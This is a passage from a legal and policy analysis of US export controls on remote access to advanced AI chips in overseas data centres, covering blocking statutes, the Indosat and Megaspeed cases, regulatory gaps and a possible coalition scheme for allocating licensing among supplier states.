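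A Dutch provider can therefore refuse a Chinese-owned customer because of the remote access rule without breaking the blocking statute. The European Commission could change this by adding the EAR to the annex, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments objected. Nothing suggests that it is about to, but a provider should check the current annex. If the EAR were added, EU companies could not comply with it, even indirectly, unless the Commission authorised them to because not complying would seriously damage their interests or the EU's. They could also sue for losses that the EAR caused them.

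*Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021) shows how this works for a continuous service. Telekom Deutschland supplied telephone and internet connections to the Hamburg branch of an Iranian bank. In November 2018, soon after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, it ended the contracts early without giving a reason. Its parent group made about half of its revenue in the United States, while the bank paid Telekom Deutschland only about 2,000 euros a month.

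The EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on complying with the listed laws applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with a listed law, the company has to prove that it had another reason. If it cannot, a national court may treat the termination as void. The court must first weigh the statute's aims against the losses the company would suffer, and consider whether the company had asked the Commission for authorisation, which Telekom Deutschland had not done.

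The facts of *Bank Melli* are much closer to a cloud contract than the trailer sale in *Fruehauf* is. A blocking law can force a provider to keep serving a customer it wants to drop, and withholding its reasons may not protect the provider. *Bank Melli* does not apply to US chip controls while they remain outside the annex to the EU blocking statute. A Chinese court might find the reasoning useful but would not have to follow it.

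### What a provider can do

Suppose China issues a blocking order against the remote access rule. The Singaporean provider, which has a sales subsidiary in Shanghai, is about to order 1,000 H100s for the Shanghai company's Singapore subsidiary. Supplying the chips without a US licence would break US law, but refusing the customer because of that law could break Chinese law.

A US licence would be the cleanest solution, because both states would then allow the service. The provider and its supplier would have to tell BIS about the customer, and the customer may object or be unable to cooperate. A decision can also take months. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, leaving 1,000 of them idle for 90 days loses about $4.3 million in revenue. BIS may also refuse the licence, in which case the provider would still face the conflict.

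The provider could ask China for an exemption instead. Its Shanghai subsidiary would have to apply, and the exemption would protect only those to whom the ministry granted it. The 2021 rules provide for a decision within 30 days. CMS found no public example of how the ministry handles such a request under Decree 835. By applying, the provider would also reveal to the Chinese government that it intends to follow American law, which would be awkward if the ministry refused.

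Caixin Global's *Inside China's Evolving Anti-Sanctions Playbook* (2026) lists restructuring, exemptions and going to court among companies' options. The provider could close its Shanghai office or make it a separate business with no say over customers abroad. This would leave fewer people and assets within China's reach, but the provider would lose sales there, and the penalties for companies that China lists can extend to their affiliates.

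The provider could more simply rent the subsidiary no more than 757 H100s, which would keep this customer just below the US threshold if the data centre has no other covered customers. The other 243 chips would earn about $4.3 million a year at the same price, so the cost depends on how quickly the provider finds another customer for them. The new chips would still need the separate licence for shipments to Malaysia.

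Refusing the customer protects the provider's supply of American chips, and most providers would probably do this if they could not get a licence. The provider would lose about $17.5 million a year from this contract, at $2 an hour, until other customers took the chips. The Shanghai company might also sue in China, where a judgment would matter much more to a provider that has property or is owed money there. If the provider has already promised the service, it may face a separate claim under its contract.

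Contract wording can reduce one of these risks while increasing the other. A clause that lets the provider end the service if US export law requires it is a good defence in an English court, but a Chinese court could treat it as evidence that the provider was carrying out an improper foreign measure. Debevoise advise companies operating in China to revise termination clauses that explicitly mention foreign sanctions and similar measures. A more general clause, covering any change in law that makes the service impractical, is safer in China but leaves more room for dispute in an English court.

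The provider could also obey the state that opposes the US rule, as Dresser-France did. Dresser-France had the French government's support, and its factory was in France. The Singaporean provider's machines, however, are in Malaysia, which has told operators to follow the US rule, and China can do little to replace the Nvidia chips that BIS would stop the provider from buying.

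## How do the laws apply to actual arrangements, and where does none apply?

Five jurisdictions are connected to the running example, but only the United States requires a licence because of who will rent the chips. The building, the provider and the users are all outside its territory. A small change in the facts can remove the US requirement, and then no export law controls the rental.

### The running example, step by step

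Suppose the Singaporean provider signs its contract with the Shanghai company's Singapore subsidiary on 5 December 2026. The 1,000 H100s are still in Taiwan, waiting for shipment to Malaysia, and the server supplier knows who will rent them.

The chips are well above the US performance threshold and their makers used American technology, so the advanced computing rule brings them under the EAR wherever they go. The supplier then needs a US licence for two separate reasons. Malaysia is one of the five countries where new shipments of advanced chips need a licence unless the buyer is American-owned. Section 744.24 also applies, because the customer has a Chinese parent and will get more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP:

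1,000 chips × 15,832 TPP per chip = 15,832,000 aggregate TPP

The total is about 32 percent above the threshold. The supplier has to apply for the licence because it is sending the chips. The subsidiary does not file an application, even though section 744.24 applies because of its ownership. It could still break the EAR by lying about its parent.

BIS might also apply its older 2023 licence requirement, because the provider is buying all 1,000 chips for one Chinese-owned tenant. BIS presumes denial under that requirement but reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case. The supplier would want to know which policy BIS will use before the provider promises a starting date.

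The other four jurisdictions require much less:

| Connecting factor | Jurisdiction | What its export law requires | Of whom | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre's site | Malaysia | Nothing for the rental; notice and possibly a permit if the chips later leave | Provider | None |
| Provider's nationality | Singapore | Nothing for the rental; possibly a permit if chips or controlled technology leave or pass through Singapore | Provider | None |
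| Chips' origin, with the customer's ownership | United States | A licence because of the country and because of the customer | Supplier | Possible, with China |
| Chips' origin | Taiwan | Possibly a permit for the shipment | Exporter in Taiwan | None |
| Customer's location and ownership | Singapore, China | Nothing for the rental, but China could forbid compliance with the US rule | Provider and supplier | Possible, with the United States |

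Neither Malaysia nor Singapore requires the provider to serve this customer, so it can follow US law without breaking theirs. China's Commerce Ministry has only warned of countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). If China ordered companies not to comply with the US rule, the provider could face penalties there for refusing the subsidiary. A US licence to serve the subsidiary would remove the conflict.

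The answer would be different if the chips had already arrived. If they were serving Japanese customers in Malaysia, the provider itself would need a licence to switch them to the subsidiary. If they had been serving the subsidiary since before 19 November, the provider would have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

### Changing one fact at a time

Each row below changes one fact and leaves the others alone. The Chinese-designed chips perform as well as the H100.

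| Change | US licence because of the country? | US licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Yes | Yes (15,832,000 TPP) |
| 500 chips | Yes | No (7,916,000 TPP) |
| 500 chips at each of two linked sites in Malaysia | Yes | Yes (15,832,000 TPP) |
| Chinese-designed chips, made with US equipment | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese-designed chips, made without US technology | No | No |
| Data centre in Virginia | No | Probably not |
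| US provider | No, if the exporter files reports | Yes |
| Singaporean-owned customer with users in China | Yes | No |
| Finished model in place of bare machines | Yes | Depends on how BIS counts |

The supplier still needs the licence to ship 500 chips to Malaysia, and BIS can use that licence to control who rents them. Its January 2026 policy for chips going to China and Macau, published in the Federal Register, already requires applicants to list remote users with links to eight places. If BIS attached a similar condition to licences for Malaysia, the 12,000,000 TPP threshold would matter much less for new chips there. The threshold matters more in a country like Germany, where the shipment itself needs no licence.

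Two sites with 500 chips each exceed the threshold only if they are linked. Morrison Foerster's summary of the definition joins the conditions with "and", so read literally, linked sites must share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Two sites that only store each other's backups would then count separately. BIS could reply that the conditions describe a single idea, a group of sites that works as one data centre. It is also unclear whether a customer's own software can link sites that the provider runs separately. If it can, the provider might exceed the threshold without realising it, although the licence requirement depends on knowledge.

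A chip designed in China is still subject to US law if the factory that made it used the specified American equipment. If no such technology was involved, the chips are outside the EAR, and BIS cannot use them as a basis for controlling the rental. China's export law could apply if the chips were exported from China. BIS could still restrict what Americans do for the provider, or add the provider to the Entity List if it trained models with military uses.

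If the data centre is in Virginia, there is probably no transaction for section 744.24 to cover, and BIS announced the rule as a measure against the use of "data centers in third countries". But other parts of US law would apply after the move to Virginia. The provider's staff there would become US persons, who need a licence to support military intelligence work in China. The weights of any model the subsidiary trained would also be subject to the EAR while they were in Virginia, unless the subsidiary published them. Sending them to China from Virginia would be an export, unlike sending them from Malaysia. Since BIS has removed its general control on model weights, that export would normally not need a licence, but BIS could require one for a particular model or recipient.

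The country requirement does not apply to an American provider in Malaysia as long as the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The customer requirement still applies. The provider would also need a licence for any service that it knew would support Chinese military intelligence, even if the service used a single chip.

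Section 744.24 does not cover a customer that is owned and run from Singapore but has engineers in Shanghai, even though those engineers could do the same work on the same machines as the Shanghai company's. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep computing power from Chinese organisations, since a Singaporean company has its own reasons not to share its models. It makes less sense if most of the company's staff and computers are in China, where the authorities can demand access to them.

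### Access to a finished model

Using a finished model is harder to classify. Under the reasoning in BIS's 2014 opinion, the subsidiary does not receive the model when it sends questions and gets answers. Section 744.24 may still cover the chips that produce the answers.

If the provider reserves all 1,000 chips to run a model for the subsidiary, it provides 15,832,000 TPP of computing "for" a covered customer. The subsidiary's lack of control over the machines would be a weak defence, because the rule does not require control.

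A shared service raises a different problem, because TPP measures what a chip can do and gives no obvious way to divide a chip among people who take turns using it. Suppose an American AI company rents the 1,000 chips and sells access to its model to 50,000 subscribers, including the Shanghai company's subsidiary. At any moment, the subsidiary may be using a small part of one chip, or none, but its next question could go to any of the 1,000.

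The law firms' summaries suggest slightly different ways to count computing power toward the threshold. Morrison Foerster write that the control applies when "access" exceeds the threshold, which could mean counting every chip that might process the subsidiary's requests. Wiley Rein's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, refers to the computing power that the data centre will "provide" to the entity, which suggests counting only the subsidiary's share. The first method could require a licence for almost any large AI service abroad with one Chinese-owned subscriber, while the second would leave out nearly all such services. Neither summary replaces BIS's own definition, so a provider with a shared service should ask BIS how to count before relying on either method.

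### The Blackwell chips in Jakarta

The best-documented case resembles the running example but is more than twice the size. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta, where a Shanghai company was using them. According to PC Gamer's summary of the newspaper's account, the Silicon Valley server manufacturer Aivres bought the chips from Nvidia and sold them in 32 server racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Indosat reportedly had its Shanghai customer lined up before it bought the servers.

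The customer was INF Tech, a start-up developing AI for finance and health. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* notes that INF Tech was not on the Entity List and describes this kind of access as legal. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* (2025) says that nothing in the arrangement appeared to break US law.

These are journalists' judgments, but the rules of the time mostly support them. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia generally did not need a licence then, and BIS treated the rental as a service. Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist since 2023, owned a third of Aivres's parent. That share is below the 50 percent threshold in the Affiliates Rule, so Inspur's stake alone would not have brought Aivres under the rule even if BIS had not suspended the rule.

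Indosat's ownership is more complicated. The Qatari company Ooredoo bought 65 percent of Indosat in 2008, and in 2022 Indosat merged with Hutchison's Asian telecoms business in a $6 billion deal, according to Fortune (2026). Hutchison is based in Hong Kong, which US export controls treat as part of China, as Morrison Foerster point out. If groups from Qatar and Hong Kong share control of a company, the headquarters test does not clearly identify its ultimate parent. The press accounts describe Indosat simply as an Indonesian company, and BIS is not known to have taken a different view.

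The strongest argument that the deal needed a licence rests on the order of events. If Indosat bought the racks because it already had a Chinese customer for them, BIS could say that Aivres shipped them "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS has since made broad claims about the legality of such earlier deployments, and its argument would fit this deployment better than it would fit a cloud with hundreds of customers. But INF Tech neither bought nor received the servers, and no court or agency is known to have found a violation.

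The same deal would clearly need a licence today. At the B200 rating given earlier, the chips have an aggregate TPP of about 2,300 × 36,000 = 82.8 million, nearly seven times the threshold. Five of the 32 racks would exceed it. Aivres would also need a licence, whoever the customer was, because Indonesia is one of the five listed countries. If INF Tech still rents the machines, Indosat has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue.

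### Megaspeed in Singapore and Malaysia

Megaspeed matches the running example's geography more closely. The company is based in Singapore, its subsidiary Speedmatrix operates in Malaysia, and the reported customer in Johor was China's Alibaba. The chips came from Nvidia.

Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. If it sent restricted hardware to China without a US licence, that was illegal both before and after the November rule. Megaspeed is also suspected of letting Chinese companies use chips remotely while the hardware stayed in Southeast Asia. Before 19 November 2026, such rentals were generally lawful unless the chips had arrived illegally or the provider knew of a prohibited military use. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

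The public evidence does not settle either suspicion. Officials found empty racks when they raided an Indonesian office earlier this year. The equipment may have been diverted, but it may also never have arrived, or the company may have moved it lawfully to another site. Malaysia's investigation was still under way in November.

BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to the Entity List that month. A listing has immediate legal effects but is not a conviction, since BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Speedmatrix's own listing matters while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, because listing only its Singaporean parent would not automatically restrict Speedmatrix, a separate Malaysian company.

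The listing now restricts Megaspeed more than section 744.24 does. A supplier needs a licence to send Megaspeed items subject to the EAR, even if all of Megaspeed's customers are Japanese. If an unlisted provider ran the Alibaba arrangement, the November rule would require a licence to supply new chips for it, or reassign existing ones to it, above 12,000,000 TPP. Malaysia's advice against serving the seven companies, also reported in CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026), isolates Megaspeed further.

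### Gaps that BIS left by design

The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, argues that the rule's threshold is so low that the rule covers almost any AI data centre. It does take few chips to reach the threshold, but this doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. A site with 100,000 chips is below the threshold if its Chinese-owned customers use only 700 H100s, which have an aggregate TPP of about 11.1 million.

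A rental can therefore require no licence. If a German provider rents 700 H100s in Frankfurt to the Shanghai company's subsidiary, the chips are subject to the EAR, but neither their destination nor the customer triggers a licence requirement. EU law does not generally control the rental of bare machines. The United States and Germany could each make a rule for this case, but neither has, apart from controls on weapons and certain military uses.

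BIS's other choices leave several legal questions open:

- **Does one customer's use of several providers count together?** The threshold applies to a data centre or to linked data centres. If a covered customer rents 500 H100s from each of two unrelated companies, the totals appear to stay separate unless the sites are linked. Neither provider may know about the other.
- **How much Chinese ownership is enough?** Section 744.24 asks where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Chinese shareholder with 40 percent may have great influence over a company without being its parent.
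- **What counts as a recommender system?** A model that recommends products but also answers general questions does not clearly fall inside or outside the exemption.
- **Who controls the trained model?** A customer below the threshold can train a model in Malaysia and take the weights to China without exporting anything under US law, and BIS has removed the one control that might have covered the largest models.

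The threshold and the exemption also save BIS work. If every rental needed a licence, officials would have to review thousands of small customers who could not train a leading model. But the threshold is based on computing speed at one site, even though the risk depends on what a customer can do with all its computers over time.

### Gaps where there is nothing to license

Other gaps exist because US export law applies only when there is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. BIS can lower a threshold by amending its rules, but it cannot as easily regulate an arrangement that involves none of these transactions.

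The clearest example is a service that has continued unchanged since before 19 November 2026. Indosat's is one if INF Tech has used the same chips throughout. BIS's threat to restrict future shipments matters less to a provider that plans to run its existing machines until they wear out.

A change in the customer's ownership creates another problem. Suppose a Japanese company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and a Chinese company buys it halfway through the contract. The customer now has a Chinese parent and is above the threshold, but the provider has only continued the service. BIS could say that the end use changed on the day of the acquisition. It would still have to explain how the provider transferred the chips, and whether the provider must stop the service at once or can wait for a licence.

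Chips made without American technology leave a smaller gap today, but BIS cannot close it by rewriting its customer test, because US export law does not apply to those chips. Most host states have no rule on renting them out.

The host states have jurisdiction. Malaysia could require a licence for large rentals in Johor whatever the chips' origin, and it could apply the rule to existing contracts, subject to its own constitution and treaties. It has not passed such a law. Malaysia therefore only needs legislation to close the gap, while the United States also faces the question of its power over machines in another country.

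### Chinese-owned data centres in the United States

One gap is inside the United States. A Chinese-owned company in Virginia can buy advanced chips from a seller in Texas without an export licence, because the chips stay in the country. BIS's older headquarters test applies only outside the United States, and section 744.24 probably does too. If the company then rents remote access to the chips to its parent in Shanghai, the chips still don't leave the country.

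The amount of computing makes no difference. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 1.6 billion, roughly 132 times the threshold in section 744.24. New chips for such a cluster would need a licence in Malaysia, for two reasons, but ordinarily would not need one in Virginia.

Other parts of the EAR still apply. The company in Virginia is a US person and needs a licence to support Chinese military intelligence or missile work. It may also need one before it shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer, and it could not later ship the chips to Shanghai without authorisation. None of these rules covers ordinary commercial training of an AI model.

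The gap comes from US export law, which gives BIS power over things that leave the country, while these chips stay in the United States. It exists even though, under international law, the United States has its strongest claim to jurisdiction over machines on its own territory, where it also has full power to enforce that claim.

There are reasons to tolerate this. A Chinese company with valuable equipment in Virginia has much to lose by breaking American law, and the authorities can stop its operations quickly. But they would first need a reason to investigate, and American providers have no general duty under the EAR to report who their customers are. By the time officials discovered a dangerous use, the company might already have sent the trained model abroad.

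The House's version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate some of this use. Access by engineers logging in from Shanghai would fit the bill's definition of remote access if the Commerce Secretary found a serious risk. Access by the Virginia company might not, because the EAR generally do not treat a company incorporated in the United States as a foreign person, even when its parent is Chinese.

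## How could a coalition of supplier states divide the responsibility?

A supplier coalition is a group of states that produce or host a controlled technology and coordinate their export controls on it. Such a coalition could choose one state to decide on each large cloud rental, but none appears to have done so as of 5 December 2026. The closest precedents concern goods such as chipmaking machines.

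### What goes wrong without a lead state

Suppose Malaysia and Singapore each passed a law like the US remote access rule. In the running example, the Singaporean provider would then need approval from three governments to rent its 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to the Shanghai company's subsidiary. If each government took 90 days and started only after the previous one had finished, the chips would sit idle for 270 days. At $2 an hour per chip, that is about $13 million in lost rent.

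The three governments could also disagree, and one refusal would be enough to stop the service. If each approved 80 percent of such applications and judged independently, the provider would get all three approvals about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). In practice they would look at the same facts and often agree, so the provider's chances would be better.

A service can also escape control altogether. The Speedmatrix case showed that none of the three governments generally controlled such rentals before 19 November 2026. A lead state prevents duplicate licences only if the other states accept its decisions, and it also needs a duty to decide so that cases are not neglected.

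### Four possible lead states

The host state has the most direct power to enforce a decision, because its officials can count the chips and shut them down. But they can inspect only sites in their own territory, so they could miss linked sites in two countries that exceed the US threshold only when counted together. A provider can also choose the most lenient host state before it builds, although moving afterwards is expensive.

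The provider's home state can demand the contracts, bills and login records that show who the customer is, and it can add up the chips at all of the provider's sites. It would need the host state's help to inspect the sites. A provider could try to avoid its home state's rules by signing contracts through a subsidiary in a lenient country. The coalition could prevent this by looking at where the provider's ultimate parent has its headquarters, as US chip rules already do for customers.

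Chip origin is the hardest factor to escape, because moving the data center or the company does not change where the chips came from. But a chip can have several origins. An H100 combines an American design, Taiwanese manufacture, Dutch lithography machines (which print the circuits) and memory usually made in South Korea. The coalition would have to make one of these states responsible, presumably the United States. The US government can find out who bought the chips, but it learns about the customers renting them mainly from the cloud provider.

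Giving the lead to whichever state first receives an application would be quick and treat all members equally. It would also let every provider file with the most lenient member, even one with no connection to the building or the company. Filing order is more useful as a tiebreaker, for example when a provider is a joint venture with two home states.

| | Host state | Provider's home state | Chips' state of origin | State of first application |
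|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Good on chips, weaker on customers | Good on customers, weaker on chips | Good on sales, weak on tenants | Depends on where the provider files |
| Power to enforce | Can shut down the machines | Can punish the company | Can stop future supply | May have none |
| Resistance to relocation | Weak before construction, stronger afterwards | Fair, if the parent's headquarters decides | Strong while chips depend on its technology | Very weak |
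| Burden on firms | One authority per host country | One authority for all sites | One authority, usually foreign | One authority of the firm's choice |
| Acceptability to members without chip industries | High for hosts | High for members with cloud companies | Low | Fair at first, lower once firms pick lenient states |

The choice of rule would greatly affect how much power the United States has. According to a census of AI cloud regions by Hawkins and colleagues, the United States would lead in one region in five if the host state were responsible, and in two in three if the provider's home state were. A rule based on origin would give it the lead in most of the world's regions.

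The provider's home state is probably the best lead for this kind of control, because the decision depends mainly on who the customer is. It is a poor choice without the host state's cooperation, because the home state cannot check that the provider is running only the chips it declared.

### How the EU decides which member state issues a licence

The European Union already combines these two factors for goods. Under its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, an exporter applies for a licence in the member state where it is resident or established, even if the goods are in another. A Dutch company exporting servers from a German warehouse applies in the Netherlands, and the licence is valid throughout the Union.

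If the exporter is not established in the EU, the member state where the goods are located decides. A Singaporean company exporting servers from the same German warehouse would therefore apply in Germany. The definition of an exporter makes this fallback less common. In the text reproduced by EU Monitor, if a contract gives someone outside the EU the right to dispose of the goods, the exporter is the contracting party established in the EU, so the authorities have a company there to hold responsible.

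If the goods are located in a different state from the licensing authority, the authority must consult that state, which normally has 10 working days to object. An objection binds the authority, and silence counts as consent. Any other member state that fears for its essential security interests can only ask the authority to refuse the licence, and the consultation that follows is not binding.

The regulation uses a similar rule for technical assistance, which resembles cloud computing more closely than a shipment does. The supplier's home state decides. If the supplier is from outside the EU, the member state from which it provides the assistance decides.

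EU members share a control list, a customs union and a court that can settle what the regulation means. Singapore, Malaysia and the United States share none of these, so a coalition that copied the EU's rule would first have to agree on which rentals need a licence. It would also need its own way of settling disputes.

### Sharing refusals

A lead state's refusal achieves little if the customer can get the same computing power from a provider in another member state. Export control officials call this undercutting, and two international groups deal with it differently.

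The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) coordinates exports of nuclear materials and technology. Its members tell each other when they refuse an export of listed dual-use goods. Another member should not approve an essentially identical export without first consulting the government that refused. The second government can still approve the export after hearing the reasons for the refusal.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, has a weaker practice. Members report refusals, but one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. For the more sensitive dual-use goods, a member must report approving an export that is essentially identical to one another member refused in the previous three years. The report should come within 30 days and must come within 60, by which time the goods may have arrived.

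Late reporting would be especially harmful for cloud services because a customer can start using rented chips within minutes. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 60 days, which is well short of the largest training runs but enough to train a useful model. Consultation before approval, as in the NSG, therefore suits computing better than reporting afterwards.

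Neither group assigns a lead state, and each government licenses exports under its own law. Voetelink notes that the groups have no formal basis in international law and that their decisions are not binding in themselves. Their lists still have considerable influence because members write them into national law and other states often copy them.

"Essentially identical" would also need a new meaning. Officials can compare machine tool sales by product and buyer, but for a cloud rental they would have to look at the customer's whole corporate group and the total computing power it gets from all providers. Otherwise a customer could get around a refusal by splitting its order between providers.

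### When the United States lets a partner decide

The United States has sometimes accepted another government's licence in place of its own. In February 2022 it extended its jurisdiction to many foreign-made goods bound for Russia, but it exempted goods shipped from partners that had committed to substantially similar controls. The first partners were the EU's members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and South Korea followed within weeks. If a German company wanted to sell Russia a German-made machine covered by the extension, Germany applied its own law and the United States did not require a second licence. The company could still need a US licence for American-made goods shipped from the same warehouse.

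The US Bureau of Industry and Security used a similar method for chipmaking equipment. In December 2024, it created foreign direct product rules for equipment made abroad with American technology, to limit China's production of advanced chips. It exempted shipments from a list of countries that included Japan and the Netherlands, which already had their own controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia were not on the list, so their companies could need US licences for equipment that a Japanese competitor could ship under a Japanese licence.

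The best example of responsibility moving from one state to another concerns ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. In October 2023, BIS removed the minimum share of American content needed for US controls to apply to certain lithography equipment going to advanced chip factories. It exempted equipment that was on the control list of the country from which it was first exported. Two of ASML's older models were not on the Dutch list, so the company had to apply to the US government for licences. In September 2024 the Netherlands began to require a licence for these models, and ASML then applied to the Dutch government instead.

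Through that exchange, the Netherlands regained the decision over its own company's exports, and the United States got a control that Dutch customs officers could enforce. The exchange needed no treaty, because the Netherlands changed its national law and an exception already in the US rule then applied.

The same method could work for the remote access rule, which applies worldwide. BIS could exempt shipments to data centres if the provider's home state requires an equivalent licence for the rental. Singapore and Malaysia would not qualify today, because neither requires such a licence. The rule is open for public comment, so their governments and companies can still ask BIS for such an exemption.

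The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made it easier for companies from 18 partner countries and territories to build data centres abroad, while BIS kept the licensing decisions. Companies from most other countries faced tighter limits. A coalition built on this model would share access to chips without sharing responsibility for controlling them.

### What Pax Silica has agreed

Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, is the existing group most likely to host a computing coalition, but its participants have not agreed on common export controls. It began with a declaration on 12 December 2025, though accounts differ on who signed. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom alongside the United States, while BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* lists Israel among the participants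 that did not sign. BowerGroupAsia also reports that Taiwan, the EU and Canada attended as observers.

Pax Silica grew quickly and was due to have 24 members by June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and Panama, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads the initiative, said that the EU had also joined. The European Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding. France, among the harshest critics, called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

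On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories want to protect critical infrastructure, from ports to digital platforms, and sensitive technology, including goods, software and knowledge that hostile actors could acquire for military or intelligence advantage.

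Data centres could fall under either infrastructure protection or technology transfer. Protecting them as infrastructure means keeping them running and their data safe, while controlling technology transfer includes deciding whether a Shanghai company may rent them. The declaration's language on illicit transfers could support a rule on rentals, but the published accounts do not mention one.

The ten countries that signed the AI security declaration proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience and another on supply chain cooperation. They also called for stronger enforcement of national policies, which leaves each government to apply its own law. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)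 says it leaves open how it will be implemented.

Pax Silica's most concrete project on controlled shipments is the "Silicon Highway", a planned system for verifying cargo, starting in Panama. The US State Department proposed up to $50 million for it in August 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times, the system would combine cryptographic checks on shipments with AI-assisted risk assessments, and national law would still govern customs decisions. Such a system could help show that 1,000 chips reached Malaysia, but not who used them afterwards.

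One day after the San Francisco Declaration, BIS filed the remote access rule for public inspection. The declaration changed little for Singapore, which had just signed it as a partner. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the rule added Singapore to the countries where most buyers of advanced chips need a US licence.

### Proposals for computing

No published proposal appears to specify which coalition member should license a cloud service when several have a claim, though some address parts of the problem. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argue that the United States must rally its partners to keep China from getting chipmaking equipment important to its military ambitions. A few supplier countries matter most for that equipment, but cloud services involve many more countries, because any state with enough electricity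 can host a data centre.

The think tank IAPS addresses computing directly in its analysis of the Remote Access Security Act, but it focuses on what US law should cover. Its suggested wording includes bare machines and managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. A coalition could use this wording as its common definition. The Act would strengthen the US claim but would not specify when BIS should defer to Singapore or Malaysia.

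### An illustrative allocation

The following allocation is an illustration based on these precedents, and no government has proposed it. It assumes that members adopt the remote access rule's threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP and its test of a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. Each member would write the requirement into its own law.

The provider's home state, meaning the state where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, would normally lead. If that state were outside the coalition, the lead would pass to a member that hosts the data centre:

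| Provider's home state | Host state | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Member | Home state, unless the host objects |
| Member | Outside | Home state |
| Outside | Member | Host state |
| Outside | Outside | A member whose export law covers the chips, through the chip licence |

A provider would apply before giving a covered customer more than the threshold. Within three working days, the lead state would notify the host and any member whose law covers the chips. They would have 10 working days to object, extendable once to 30, and silence would count as consent. The lead state would have to decide within 45 working days. If it missed the deadline, the host would take over.

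The lead state would also record the application and the decision, along with the customer's corporate group and the amount of computing power, in a register open to all members' licensing agencies. For three years after a refusal, any other member would have to consult the state that refused before approving a similar rental. To catch customers who split their orders, providers would also report covered customers' smaller rentals, perhaps those above a tenth of the threshold, which would mean rentals of 76 or more H100s.

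The host could veto the use of machines on its territory, as the state where goods are located can under the EU rule. If the state of origin objected, a panel of three officials from members not involved in the case would decide by majority within 20 working days. If the panel upheld the objection, the lead state would have to refuse approval. If the panel rejected it, the state of origin could not penalise the provider for the approved service but could still decline to license new chips for it. This would leave the United States its strongest power while protecting companies that had followed the lead state's decision.

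### The running example under this allocation

Suppose Singapore, Malaysia and the United States all belong to the coalition. The rental needs a licence because it is above the threshold and the customer's parent company is in Shanghai. The provider applies for the licence in Singapore.

Singapore examines the contract, the subsidiary's ownership and the planned use. Malaysia checks that the building holds the declared chips and that its operator will allow inspections. US officials check the parent company against the Entity List and their own intelligence. If nobody objects, Singapore might approve the rental for a year, forbid the subsidiary to resell its capacity and require a report every six months. Under a new exemption, BIS would accept this decision in place of its own licences for both the customer and the shipment to Malaysia.

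Suppose US officials object because they believe the parent works for the Chinese military. They would have to give the panel at least a summary of the evidence. If the panel agreed, Singapore would refuse, and the provider could offer the chips to someone else. Even with a dispute, the procedure would take at most 65 working days, or about three months, which is roughly the normal time limit for a single US licence.

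After a refusal, the subsidiary might approach a German provider. If Germany were a member, its officials would find the refusal in the register and consult Singapore first. If the subsidiary instead rented 500 H100s from each of two providers, neither rental would exceed the threshold, but both would appear in the register, so members could treat them as a single rental.

Malaysia, however, did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. With Malaysia outside the coalition, Singapore would still lead but could not count on inspections there. It could instead require the provider to send records from the machines and let an independent auditor visit, as long as Malaysian law allowed this. If the provider were also from outside the coalition, the United States would decide through its licences for new chips, much as it does now.

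### Objections

The United States may see no reason to share a decision it can already make alone. Licences also give it bargaining power, and the Emirati promises to invest in American data centres are an example. The ASML case shows that BIS can accept a partner's licence even for equipment it considers critical. But the Netherlands had unusual influence, because nobody else makes ASML's most advanced machines. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* argues that Washington favours alliances that give it control over bottlenecks, leading companies and places with critical capabilities. Singapore and Malaysia can offer sites, inspections and local evidence, which matter but are easier to replace.

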